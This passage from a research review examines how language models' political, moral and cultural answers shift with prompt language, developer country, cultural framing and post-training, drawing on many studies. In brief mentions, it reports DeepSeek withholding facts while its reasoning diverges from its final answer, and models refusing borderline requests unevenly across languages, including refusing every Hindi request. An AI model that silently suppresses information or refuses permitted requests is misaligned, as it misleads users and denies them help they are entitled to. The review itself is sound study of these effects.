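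The adaptation explanation fits the broad contrast between Chinese and English answers in the *Nature Human Behaviour* study, and the competence explanation fits the poor Hindi and Arabic scores on everyday wrongs. Neither explains why gpt-4o-mini's ratings of political violence vary so much between languages. Some effects of language may have no cultural meaning. In the small bilingual models of *Double Trouble*, even the English representations changed, and the changes were not specific to cultural concepts.

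A better test would have native speakers of every language judge the same dilemmas, then separate the dilemmas on which the groups agree from those on which they differ. A model that adapts to each group would give the same verdict across languages in the first set and match each group's verdict in the second. A model that is only less competent in some languages would depart from the speakers' judgments in both sets. Farid and colleagues' native dilemmas are close to this design, but each language has its own scenarios, so a low score in Hindi may also mean that the Hindi scenarios were harder.

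## Political and other sensitive questions asked in different languages

A model's answers to political questions may depend on who built it as well as on the language of the prompt. Developers choose the training text and the post-training rules, and some work under governments that insist on a particular account of Taiwan or Tibet. If a model built in China favours China when it answers in Chinese, the cause could be the language, the developer or both.

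### American and Chinese issues in English and Chinese

Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, tested two American models (GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3) and two Chinese ones (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3) in both English and Chinese, so they could vary either the model's country of origin or the prompt language while holding the other constant. They grouped about 13,400 news articles into topics and selected 60 issues, 30 about China from American coverage and 30 about the United States from Chinese coverage. They put each issue into 100 everyday writing requests, such as a letter to a boss or the plot of a novel. With three framings of each issue and two languages, this made 36,000 prompts. The models responded in free text, which avoids the weaknesses of forced-choice questionnaires.

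Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each answer as a refusal or as one of five stances, from entirely favourable to entirely critical. Its labels matched human labels about equally well in the two languages, with F1 scores of 0.81 in English and 0.80 in Chinese, so differences in labelling accuracy probably do not explain the results. On the issues about China, every model answered more favourably in Chinese than in English. The remaining answers were neutral, apart from a few refusals.

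| Model | Favourable, English | Favourable, Chinese | Critical, English | Critical, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 31% | 33% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 | 12% | 22% | 40% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16% | 38% | 34% | 15% |
| Qwen-3 | 13% | 39% | 27% | 11% |

The developer's country also made a difference, and a larger one in Chinese than in English. On a score of favourable answers minus critical ones, the Chinese models were about 9 points higher than the American models in English and 24 points higher in Chinese.

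On the issues about the United States, the American models became slightly more favourable in Chinese, while the Chinese models became more critical, with critical answers rising from 19% to 30%. These figures are harder to interpret because a favourable answer does not always favour the United States. The issues include closer cooperation between China and Russia against the US, and China's report on human rights in America.

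To compare the two factors, Lim and Röttger used the Jensen–Shannon divergence between distributions of stances. The average was 0.066 between languages and 0.056 between countries of origin. The difference is statistically significant but small, and it hides much larger differences on individual issues:

| Issue | Effect of language | Effect of origin |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese foreign influence campaigns | 0.35 | 0.10 |
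| China's handling of COVID-19 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Xi Jinping's approach to governance | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Treatment of Uyghurs in China | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| China's control over Tibet | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| US policy on Taiwan | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| US sports governance | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| US influence in Latin America | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Language had a significantly larger effect than origin on 11 of the 60 issues, nine of them about China. Origin had a significantly larger effect on eight, six of them about the United States. The two effects did not clearly differ on the other 41. Lim and Röttger conclude that language matters most on Chinese issues of sovereignty and human rights, but this does not fit their results for Tibet and the Uyghurs, where origin had more than twice the effect of language.

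Wording may explain part of the largest language effects. In English, "foreign influence campaigns" suggests covert interference, while the Chinese version is closer to "movement for influence abroad". The Chinese phrase for Xi's "approach to governance" means roughly "the way of governing a country" and sounds more respectful than the English. The study used only one translation of each issue, so it can't show how much of the gap would remain with a different translation.

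### Whether the developer matters more than the language

In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim about the developer's influence. They argue that models reflect the values of the country where they were built and mostly keep those values when the language changes. They asked GPT-4.1, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 whether they agreed with statements from the debating site Kialo, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned", and scored the answers on Hofstede's six cultural dimensions.

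Their main comparison cannot support this claim, because they questioned the American models in English and the Chinese models in Chinese. The comparison also includes only the statements on which the two groups disagreed, which exaggerates the gap between them.

The paper also reports every model's scores in both languages, which allows a fairer comparison. On a scale from −2 to 2, the American and Chinese pairs of models differ by about 0.12 on average when the language is the same. Changing the language changes a pair's scores by about 0.10, so the two effects are nearly equal. The models also don't group consistently by country. In English, Llama scores closer to DeepSeek than to GPT-4.1 on all six dimensions.

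Most of the changes between languages were not statistically significant, but the test could easily have missed real changes. Long-term orientation, for example, had only 24 statements. Negru and colleagues used Google Translate, and no Chinese speaker checked the translation.

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, using plain prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, they gave the same model its description and asked it to rate how the writer probably felt about the person, from very negative to very positive. They had tagged each figure with political positions, such as support for human rights or for nationalisation, so they could average the ratings by position.

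Models from Western countries were relatively favourable to figures associated with equality, minority groups and human rights. Models from China were particularly critical of figures opposed to the Chinese government. However, Buyl and colleagues report that the differences between regions were generally similar to those between the regions' main languages. The strongest pattern in their data, accounting for 55% of the variation, is a spectrum from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. Answers in English, French and Spanish lie towards the progressive end, and answers in Arabic, Chinese and Russian lie towards the conservative end.

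The study shows that a model's developer matters, but not that it matters more than language. The team tested each model only in languages it supports, so a region's average may partly reflect which languages its models answered in. Models from the same country also differ. In English, Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to figures with progressive values, as was Alibaba's Qwen than Baidu's model in Chinese.

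Amayuelas and colleagues, who tested 11 models from five countries, report the largest estimate of language's influence. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in the models' neutral passages, and the choice of model for 12%. Models from different developers showed similar patterns, so the average of ten models predicted the eleventh fairly well, with a correlation of 0.61. Language still accounted for more of the variation than the choice of model when refusals were removed.

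Some of this may come from the study's design. All the models received the same translated phrases, so a phrase with an unintended slant would affect all of them and count as an effect of language, as Amayuelas and colleagues acknowledge. Their method could also miss some differences between developers, because it compares each model's neutral passages with its own arguments for and against. If a company's model criticizes a government only mildly even when prompted to attack it, those arguments shift along with the neutral passages, and the neutral point may not move.

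Another of their tests suggests that some leanings depend on neither factor. A language model judged whether the 11 models gave equal help to people arguing for and against a position. It found unequal help in 14.5% of pairs, mostly on gender, immigration and climate change, and every model leaned the same way on those topics.

Across many topics, the language of the question seems to affect a model's answers at least as much as the developer's country does. The developer's country matters more on a few subjects, such as Tibet and the treatment of Uyghurs, on which the Chinese state enforces an official position.

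### One Ukrainian document in two languages

*The Language You Ask In* (Smirnov, 2026) closely compares two ChatGPT 5.2 answers to the same request, made once in Russian and once in Ukrainian. This kind of comparison can show how a change of language affects a single answer, which averages do not show. The request concerned a statement published in May 2019, in which dozens of Ukrainian civil society groups warned the newly elected president, Volodymyr Zelensky, not to cross certain "red lines" on security, relations with Russia and other policies. In January 2026, Smirnov gave the model the English text and asked it to translate the statement, explain its political meaning and describe the signatories.

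The two analyses largely agreed on the facts. Both said that the signatories were organisations from the period after 2014, that no trade unions or business associations had signed, and that Zelensky had won 73% of the vote. Their judgments differed:

| | Answer in Russian | Answer in Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|
| The signatories | a "quasi-elite" | a professionalised, pro-Western civic elite |
| Their role | "ideological supervision" | "watchdogs" that restrain power from below |
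| The statement | a manifesto that limits an elected government's sovereignty | a declaration of the conditions for loyalty |

Smirnov notes that the Russian answer resembles Russian state media's portrayal of Ukrainian organisations as unelected agents of the West. The Ukrainian answer uses the vocabulary of Western political science, which Smirnov does not treat as neutral either. Smirnov thinks the answers most likely differ because different kinds of outlet dominate the training text about these groups in each language. The experiments by Waight and colleagues make this explanation plausible.

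The case is only an illustration, because there was just one conversation in each language, and a second one in Russian might have used milder words. ChatGPT also translated the statement before analysing it, so a loaded word in its own translation could have influenced the analysis. Smirnov acknowledges the lack of repeated trials and provides the full transcripts.

### Refusals, omissions and unstated assumptions

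The Russian and Ukrainian answers agreed on the facts but differed in their evaluation of them. A model can also refuse to answer in one language, or leave out facts that it gives in another. In a study that records only stances, either may look like a change of position.

Refusals were rare in Lim and Röttger's data, but they were concentrated on a few topics. On Chinese foreign surveillance, the models refused 19% of requests in Chinese and 3% in English. The Chinese models refused 21% of requests on this topic, and the American models refused 1.5%. Refusal was one of the categories in the divergence figures, so refusals account for part of the gap on this issue. On the treatment of Uyghurs, refusals stayed at or below 3% in both languages and for both origins, so the large difference between developers is almost entirely a difference in stance.

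Counting refusals would miss most of the suppression that *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found in DeepSeek. Of the 646 politically sensitive topics tested, only 12 produced an error or an empty reply. But DeepSeek's reasoning often did not match its final answer, especially when a prompt mentioned the Chinese government or contained language that could mobilise people. In some types of answer, words about facts, transparency and governance tended to be missing, though the reply would look complete to a reader.

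Models can also make a political assumption without telling the user. In *We're Cooked!*, Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026) asked eight models, in 17 languages, to translate a recipe into the language of an unnamed "enemy", "aggressor", "coloniser" or "neighbour". All eight chose Russian when the request was in Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian or Azerbaijani, and Arabic when it was in Hebrew. This may be only a guess about whom the user meant, and it does not show that a model takes the user's side in a conflict.

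In response to the ambiguity, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked the user to name the language more often than the other models did. DeepSeek, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 often justified their choice of language by referring to a war, an occupation or colonial rule. Here too, a developer's country is only a rough guide to a model's behaviour. Gorovaia and colleagues say in their summary that the Chinese models resolve conflicts silently, but their detailed results show this only for Qwen 3.7 Plus. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, an American model, chose from about as wide a range of languages as the Chinese models did.

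### Three generations of OpenAI models

Comparing older and newer models can show whether drift shrinks in later ones. In *Same Model, Different Politics?*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave the Political Compass test to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 in English and Spanish, with French as a further check. Each model answered three times in each of six roles, one neutral and five from Argentine politics. The table shows how far the average score moved from the English one. Positive numbers mean a shift to the right on the economic axis and towards authority on the social axis. An asterisk marks a shift that the team could not distinguish from zero.

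| Model | Spanish, economic | Spanish, social | French, economic | French, social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +1.05 | −0.09* | +2.24 | +2.51 |
| GPT-4o | −0.28 | −0.33 | −0.67 | −0.91 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.32* | −0.58 | −0.10* | −0.73 |

The gap between Spanish and English answers shrank on the economic axis but grew on the social axis, where GPT-5.2 was more libertarian in Spanish than in English. On a plot of both axes, the Spanish answers were 1.05 points from the English ones for GPT-3.5, 0.43 for GPT-4o and 0.66 for GPT-5.2. The distance between French and English answers fell from 3.4 to 1.1 and then to 0.7. Both gaps with English were smaller for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-3.5, though neither closed completely.

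Averaging over the roles may hide some of the effect of language. In the team's other study, described earlier, GPT-5.2 moved 1.7 points to the left on the economic scale in French, compared with 0.1 here. Most answers in the present study come from a model playing a role, and a role such as "libertarian" could keep its answers more stable across languages than its default settings do.

The Political Compass runs from −10 to 10, so a shift of half a point is small. Every model stayed on the economic left and the libertarian side in all three languages. But the models are close to one another. GPT-5.2's social shift in Spanish is about 80% of the average distance between the three models in English, and GPT-3.5 is to the left of GPT-4o in English but to its right in Spanish. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found shifts of a similar size, often 0.5 to 0.8 points, across 14 languages.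 Models given a political persona still stayed near the expected part of the compass. Language therefore matters much more for ranking models than for identifying their general leaning.

### How much a user would notice

In *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, an article in The Argument, Piper (2025) concludes that people who use language models around the world are mostly having the same conversation. Piper paid human translators to put 15 questions into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. Some of the questions came from the World Values Survey and others were requests for advice. ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp answered each question three times per language.

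All three models told a woman whose husband had hit her that it was not her fault, whichever language she used. In every language, ChatGPT urged a parent who disapproved of a gay son to listen and reconsider. Piper did find exceptions. When a user planned to attend a protest against new labour laws, DeepSeek was supportive in English, but in Chinese it also tried to talk the user out of going and suggested lawful petitions instead. ChatGPT gave advice on protesting even in Chinese, so the change in DeepSeek's answer depended on both the language and the model's developer.

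The small March 2026 test described in the opening section led to the opposite conclusion with newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6. It collected 20 scores from 0 to 100 for each topic in each language. In Arabic, homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion generally scored lower, and religion scored higher. Scores for gender equality changed little.

The two tests conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found stable answers on gender equality. On abortion, the models Piper tested usually declined to agree or disagree in any language, which would hide differences that a numerical score would show. The results differ most clearly on homosexuality, but the tasks were different, and a model could rate homosexuality somewhat lower in Arabic and still advise a parent to be kind to a gay son.

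The scale also affects what each test can detect. A 100-point scale shows a fall from 85 to 70, but a model could answer "agree" at both levels. In the March test, the standard deviation of a topic's score across languages was typically 6 to 7 points for the two larger models and about 4 for the two smaller ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only three answers per language, Piper could have detected a reversal but not a shift of 4 to 7 points.

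Piper's models were more likely to refuse borderline questions in English and French than in Hindi, Arabic or Chinese, but in the March test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused all 20 requests in Hindi. A user might notice these refusals more than any change in a score, but they are not evidence of the model's views on the topics.

Piper suggests that the answers may be similar because the models reason in English and then translate. Claude's visible reasoning was in English in the few conversations where Piper saw it. The explanation also fits Li and colleagues' finding that the language of reasoning affected blame rates more than the language of the dilemma did. It remains a guess for ChatGPT, because OpenAI does not publish that model's reasoning.

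Tijl De Bie, one of Buyl's co-authors, argues in Dolan (2026), *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, that each effect may be small in isolation but could still matter because so many people use these models. The differences also vary widely around the average. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues. In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, the stance stayed the same under four alternative ways of prompting, which included other languages. No model changed its stance on the blockade of Qatar, while Mistral changed its stance on 19 of the 24 issues. When Lim and Röttger had GPT-4o-mini write about Xi Jinping's approach to governance, its texts were mostly neutral in English and most often supportive in Chinese.

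## Naming a country or culture in the prompt

A prompt in Chinese does not ask the model to answer as a Chinese person would, although the model may respond as if it did. Users and researchers can make that request openly with a cultural frame, an explicit instruction or detail that names a country, a culture or a kind of person. Consider three ways to ask whether abortion is justifiable:

1. in English;
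2. in Arabic;
3. in English, with the instruction "answer as a typical person from Egypt".

The second prompt still asks whether abortion is justifiable, but in a different language. The third changes the task, because the correct answer now depends on what Egyptians think, and a survey can show whether the model got it right. A more conservative answer to the second prompt than to the first is cross-language drift, while a more conservative answer to the third may just mean that the model followed the instruction.

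To separate the two cues, researchers add a fourth prompt, in Arabic with the Egyptian frame, which completes a two-by-two design. The effect of language is the difference between the English and Arabic answers, measured once without the frame and once with it. The effect of the frame is the difference between answers with and without it, measured in each language. If Arabic is only a weak cue to information that the frame gives explicitly, switching to Arabic should matter much less once the frame is there. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) extends the design with mismatched prompts, such as a request in Chinese to answer as an American.

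Any added text can change a model's answers, so answers to prompts that name a country or culture also need to be compared with survey data or with answers to prompts containing meaningless added text. Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, cite a 2024 study by Mukherjee and colleagues (not the team behind *Double Trouble*) in which random strings changed answers about as much as cultural prompts did.

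### Five GPT models on the cultural map

In an earlier study of five countries, an early GPT model still misrepresented local values when the prompt named the country. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) followed this up with a much larger test in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, published in PNAS Nexus in 2024. They used only English, so their study compares the first and third prompts. They gave five OpenAI models the ten survey questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. Each model answered first as "an average human being", then as an average person born and living in each of 107 countries and territories. For all models except GPT-3, they averaged over ten wordings of the instruction. They then measured the straight-line distance on the map between the model's position and each country's.

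When the prompt named no country, all five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o's distance was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. Naming a country reduced the average distance for every model, especially the newer ones.

| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Share of countries that came closer |
|---|---|---|---|
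| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71% |

The averages combine very different results. For Jordan, GPT-4o's distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36. For Finland it rose from 0.20 to 2.43, for Switzerland from 0.45 to 2.48, and for Taiwan from 2.40 to 3.94. The results for Luxembourg and Andorra also got much worse.

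GPT-4o's default answers were already so close to Finland's values that they had almost no room to improve. But a model with an accurate representation of Finnish values would have left its answers nearly unchanged, and the frame moved GPT-4o's by at least 2.23 units (2.43 − 0.20). The default answers were far from Taiwan's values, so a lack of room to improve can't explain Taiwan's result.

### Language and frame compared

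In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, first released in 2025, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) varied both the language of the prompt and the culture it named. They paired 11 countries with one language each and gave ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, 63 questions from Hofstede's questionnaire and the World Values Survey (WVS). First-language speakers checked the translations. Unframed prompts asked for the perspective of "a human", while framed prompts named a nationality, as in "an American person". The team ran each prompt 12 times and collected 332,640 answers between November 2024 and April 2025.

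For each question, they first checked whether the models' answers differed between countries in the same pattern as people's answers. A correlation of 1 would mean the patterns matched perfectly.

| Prompt | Hofstede dimensions | WVS questions |
|---|---|---|
| Local language, no country named | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Local language, country named | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| English, country named | 0.53 | 0.44 |

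Changing the language changed the answers about as much as naming a country did, but the changes had little to do with how the populations differ. Adding the local language to a frame even lowered the correlation. Amayuelas and colleagues also found no match with survey values, although with only 16 languages they could have missed weak correlations.

For each country, the second analysis in *LLMs and Cultural Values* correlates the models' answers across up to 23 WVS questions with the national averages. An unframed English prompt gives one set of answers that can be compared with every country, so this analysis covers all four cells of the two-by-two design. The correlations below are averages over the ten models.

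| People in | English, no frame | Local language, no frame | English, framed | Local language, framed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| India | −0.03 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| China | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Germany | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Over all 11 countries, the average correlation was 0.47 with the local language alone, 0.55 with an English frame naming the country or culture, and 0.57 with both. For Egypt, the frame asked for an Arab person's answers and raised the correlation by 0.39, while Arabic raised it by only 0.17. Using both did slightly worse than the frame alone. For China, the language added 0.14, the frame 0.19 and both together 0.29, which is close to the sum of the separate gains. For India, Hindi helped slightly more than the frame.

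No combination of cues brought Egypt, India or China close to Germany's 0.81 without any cue. Whatever the prompt, the models' answers usually matched those of people in Germany, the Netherlands, the United States and Japan best. When told in English to answer as an Indian person, the models gave answers that correlated at 0.72 with Americans' answers and at 0.20 with Indians'. Chinese and European models showed much the same bias as American ones.

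### A more favourable result for language

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* presents language as a more useful cue. The September 2025 study tested eight models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 144 WVS questions, covering eight languages and ten countries. The models estimated what percentage of people would choose each option, rather than choosing an answer themselves.

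The score for a question starts from the Wasserstein distance. This is the average number of steps along the answer scale that responses would have to move to turn the model's distribution into the country's. For a question with N options,

alignment = 1 − (Wasserstein distance) / (N − 1)

Unlike the Jensen–Shannon distance, this measure takes the order of the options into account. The averages over the eight models were as follows.

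| People in | English, no frame | Local language, no frame | English, framed | Local language, framed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.836 | 0.859 |
| Germany | 0.841 | 0.861 | 0.861 | 0.877 |

The two cues had equal effects, and those effects were almost additive. For China, using both closed a quarter of the gap between the models' score on unframed English prompts and a perfect score. Adding five examples of how people in the country had actually answered other questions raised the scores further, to 0.877 for China and 0.890 for Germany in the local language.

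Individual models differed a lot. For GPT-4, switching to Chinese raised the score for China by 0.037, while the frame raised it by only 0.010. For GPT-5, the frame raised it by 0.061, and adding Chinese to the frame added only 0.003. Adding German to a German frame made no difference for GPT-5. If later models resemble GPT-5, the language of a prompt will matter little once the prompt names the country.

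The difference in task probably explains much of the disagreement with Rigouts Terryn and Bulté. A model asked in Chinese to predict how people will respond can sensibly guess that those people are Chinese. The language helps identify the population in that task, but it may only disturb the choice when the model is asked for a single answer. Spanish identified the population less precisely and may have moved the models towards an average of many countries.

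### Language as an unintended frame

Unlike survey questions, most requests to a chatbot don't bring a population to mind. Jain and Chopra wrote 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health, business and education, based on real conversations with ChatGPT, and removed everything that pointed to a culture. Five small and medium-sized models, including Qwen3-14B and Aya-32B, answered each request ten times in English, Chinese, Hindi, Brazilian Portuguese, Swahili and Hebrew.

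The researchers translated all the answers into English and had another model, Command A, sort them into six cultures: Western, Indian, Chinese, African, Latin American and Jewish. Command A assigned most answers to the culture associated with their original language. So the language had acted as a cultural frame, even though the prompts didn't specify one.

The judge had no "none of these" option, so a small detail, such as a currency or an odd phrase left by the translation, could decide the label. An answer can also have an Indian context without expressing Indian values. Someone who asks in Hindi about savings may be glad to read about Indian banks.

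Language also affected factual accuracy. When Qwen3-14B answered more than 750 questions about customs in 29 regions, its accuracy differed significantly between the six languages. Adding random strings to the questions lowered accuracy but did not produce differences of similar size, so simple sensitivity to wording is an unlikely cause.

In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argin and colleagues (2025) found that models often default to English-centred answers when prompted in other languages, but give much more local ones when the prompt supplies the cultural context. They call this difference the "explicit-implicit localization gap". A model's failure to adapt to a language is therefore poor evidence that it lacks the cultural knowledge.

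### When users say where they are from

Users can tell a model their country, as in "I am from India", without asking it to play a role. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) added sentences like this to ten personal dilemmas on topics such as arranged marriage and whether to challenge a manager. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave advice to users from ten countries, and two other models rated the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist).

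All three models gave more collectivist advice when the user named a country. The size of this effect is uncertain because the comparison relies on a single set of English answers without a country. With the country held constant, switching from English to the local language moved Claude's advice 0.14 points towards collectivism and Gemini's 0.14 points towards individualism. GPT-5.4 showed no significant change. Both shifts are small, and neither would remain significant after a strict correction for testing three models.

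The way a prompt names a country also matters. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, a 2026 study of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, compares telling the model that the user is from a country, asking it to play a person from there, and asking it in the third person how people there would answer. The third-person question moved answers towards the survey data most reliably in three of the four models. The gains were largest on religion, gender roles and work, while questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult.

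This suggests that a model can contain more information about a population than its answers show when it plays a member of that population. Someone who wants to learn what Egyptians think should probably ask the model that directly instead of asking it to answer as an Egyptian.

### Whether a successful frame shows understanding

Naming a country in the prompt can bring a model's answers close to the national average even if the model is repeating clichés, so a close match doesn't show that it understands the culture. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Gemini described a Dutch person's ideal job as organising bicycle tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories. Llama, asked to answer as a Russian, began several answers with "Comrade".

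Exaggerated differences between countries are harder to spot. One WVS question asks which qualities children should learn at home. Independence was chosen by 58% of people in India and 70% in Germany. The models chose it in 25% of their answers for India and 98% for Germany, widening the gap from 12 points to 73. For hard work, the gap between China and Germany grew from 31 points to 78. These figures average over all three kinds of prompt, so the frame alone does not explain the exaggeration.

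On other questions, the same models' answers varied too little between countries. When people were asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, the standard deviation of the national averages was 59% of their mean. For the models, it was 29% when English prompts named a country and only 10% when the language alone changed.

The correlations in that study's first table would not reveal either error. If a model put every country in the right order but made all the gaps six times their true size, or half their true size, its correlation would still be perfect. A study of framing therefore also has to report the size of the differences.

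The advice models give Japanese users may reflect an outdated stereotype. Jeripity Venkata reports that all three models gave these users more group-oriented advice than survey answers would predict, while advice for the other countries was, on average, less group-oriented than predicted. But the predictions come from survey items on topics such as divorce, religion and obedience, rescaled to match the ratings of the advice. National averages on these topics are only a rough guide to what a Japanese person would advise a friend, so the result is suggestive at best.

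When a prompt names a country, the model's answers can also leave out the disagreement among its people. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, sampled 2,000 simulated respondents from Gemma 4 31B for each kind of prompt and placed them on the Inglehart–Welzel map. Many landed on exactly the same points, while real respondents were spread widely. Naming a country moved the average in the right direction, but not far enough.

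Some of this sameness comes from the instruction, since requesting a "typical" person invites one typical answer. Such an answer is little help to an Egyptian user who disagrees with most Egyptians, or to a researcher who wants to simulate a survey.

### Personas built from survey answers

Abels and colleagues tried to restore the missing variety. They turned real WVS respondents' answers to the questions behind the map into short descriptions of each person's values. A model then answered other survey questions as each of these people, and the team averaged the answers to simulate a country. They tested 12 models, including versions of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 and Gemma 4, on ten countries, nine of which lie at the edges of the map.

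For most combinations of model and country, these value personas predicted national averages better than a country name did. They also did better than personas built from age, education and other social characteristics. The gains were largest for countries that models usually represent poorly, such as Ghana. Adding the person's nationality to the value descriptions made only a modest difference.

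The answers were still less varied than people's, so the team adjusted the probabilities afterwards. A higher temperature spreads them out but usually shifts the average towards the middle of the scale. The team's correction adds a second factor that restores the average:

qₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/T) × exp(β rₖ)

Here pₖ is the model's probability for option k, rₖ is the option's number on the scale, and T is the temperature. After choosing T, one solves for the β that keeps the average unchanged.

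Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 10%, 80%, 8%, 1.5% and 0.5% to the five options on a scale, so its average answer is 2.03. A temperature of 3 lowers the second option's probability to 41% but raises the average to 2.43. The correction returns the average to 2.03 and gives the second option about 45% and the first 32%. The variance is then more than three times its original value.

The team chose the temperature for each question using only the other questions, and the adjusted distributions came much closer to the human ones. This is only a partial fix, because it needs survey data from the country being modeled. The test questions also came from the same survey as the personas, and the method predicts how populations answer, not how individuals do.

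Its success is also evidence against the idea that naming a country is enough for a model to represent the people there accurately. The models could often predict what someone with given values would say about another topic, but the country's name did not give them an accurate picture of which values people there hold and in what proportions.

### Role-play and the model's default

A model that answers differently as a Jordanian than as a Finn does not necessarily have a blurred value position, because each prompt gives it a reason to change its answer. Tao and colleagues moved GPT-4o across most of the map by naming Jordan, but saw no systematic effect from their ten wordings of the instruction. These results are compatible with a stable default, at least in English.

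Researchers testing a model's default answers have to ask questions that don't name a country or culture, then compare the answers across languages, wordings and runs. Including answers to prompts that do name one would make a model look unstable when it was only following the prompt.

Unframed questions have their own problem because they don't specify who is supposed to be answering. When Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked how important leisure time is, GPT-4 sometimes gave the highest rating and sometimes the lowest, explaining that "as an artificial intelligence" it needs no leisure. They found similar switching in other models and left these prompts out of their main analysis. GPT-4 may have given contradictory answers simply because it interpreted "your life" in the question in two ways.

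A prompt that mentions the user's home country falls between a frame and an ordinary question. The mention is a good reason to change advice about a family conflict, because the relatives' expectations affect the outcome. It is no better a reason than the prompt's language to change an answer about whether abortion is justifiable, unless the user wants to know what people in that country would say.

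## What supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation change

Post-training strongly influences a model's default answers, which are the ones it gives when a prompt names no country or kind of person. Researchers can study this in open-weight models whose developers publish checkpoints, which are copies saved at different points in training. They ask the base model, the checkpoint saved after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and the finished assistant the same questions, and see when the answers change.

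### Unequal effects in the models of 2023

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared nine checkpoints from the Llama 2 and Mistral families on 245 GlobalOpinionQA questions that people in each of seven countries had answered. The base version of Llama 2 agreed with Nigerians 2.5 percentage points more than with Americans. Llama 2 Chat, the assistant built from it, agreed with Americans 3.5 points more than with Nigerians. The gap in favour of Americans grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points over Jordanians and from 1.4 to 3.1 points over Chinese respondents. The gaps between Americans and both Germans and Australians did not change significantly. Other models showed similar trends.

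These shifts are small and may partly reflect the assistants' greater certainty rather than a change in their opinions, since greater certainty alone can lower a similarity score.

Post-training also helped some speakers of English more than others. In one test, the models read transcripts of a word-guessing game and had to name the secret word. The base models did badly whether the players were American, Nigerian or Indian. SFT raised one Mistral model's accuracy by 29 points for American players, 20 for Nigerians and 15 for Indians.

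The developers were aiming for English assistants, but several other languages also benefited. About 13% of the SFT data for one assistant, Tülu 2, turned out to be in languages other than English, and its reading comprehension improved in all nine languages tested. Zephyr's SFT data were 99.9% English, and it became significantly worse at finding answers in a passage in six of the nine. All four assistants got worse at that task in Bengali, which accounted for only 71 of Tülu's 1.3 million training examples.

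Ryan and colleagues also found a bias in a reward model that preference optimisation did not pass on to the assistant. They used the reward model behind an assistant called Starling to score answers to 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, with each of 181 countries as the answer. Its ranking of countries correlated at 0.93 with Americans' opinions of countries in a 2017 Gallup poll. Yet the assistant trained with this reward model ranked countries much as its base model did. Ryan and colleagues suggest that such questions were rare in preference training, so the reward model's bias had no effect.

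### Following stances through training

Published checkpoints differ in many ways at once. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained the models themselves, so they could vary the data and the algorithm separately. They started from four base models (Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion) and tested them repeatedly during training.

Their 550 questions cover 11 topics, including abortion, immigration, religion and the death penalty. They are based on prompts that people in 75 countries wrote for an earlier project. Each model answered each question five times at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral, and the team averaged these probabilities over the 50 questions on each topic to get the model's value position on it. In a sample of 100 answers, GPT-4o's labels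 matched the researchers' own 92% of the time.

They describe changes in this position with two measures. Drift magnitude is the change in one stance's share between the start and end of a training stage:

drift magnitude = share at the end − share at the start

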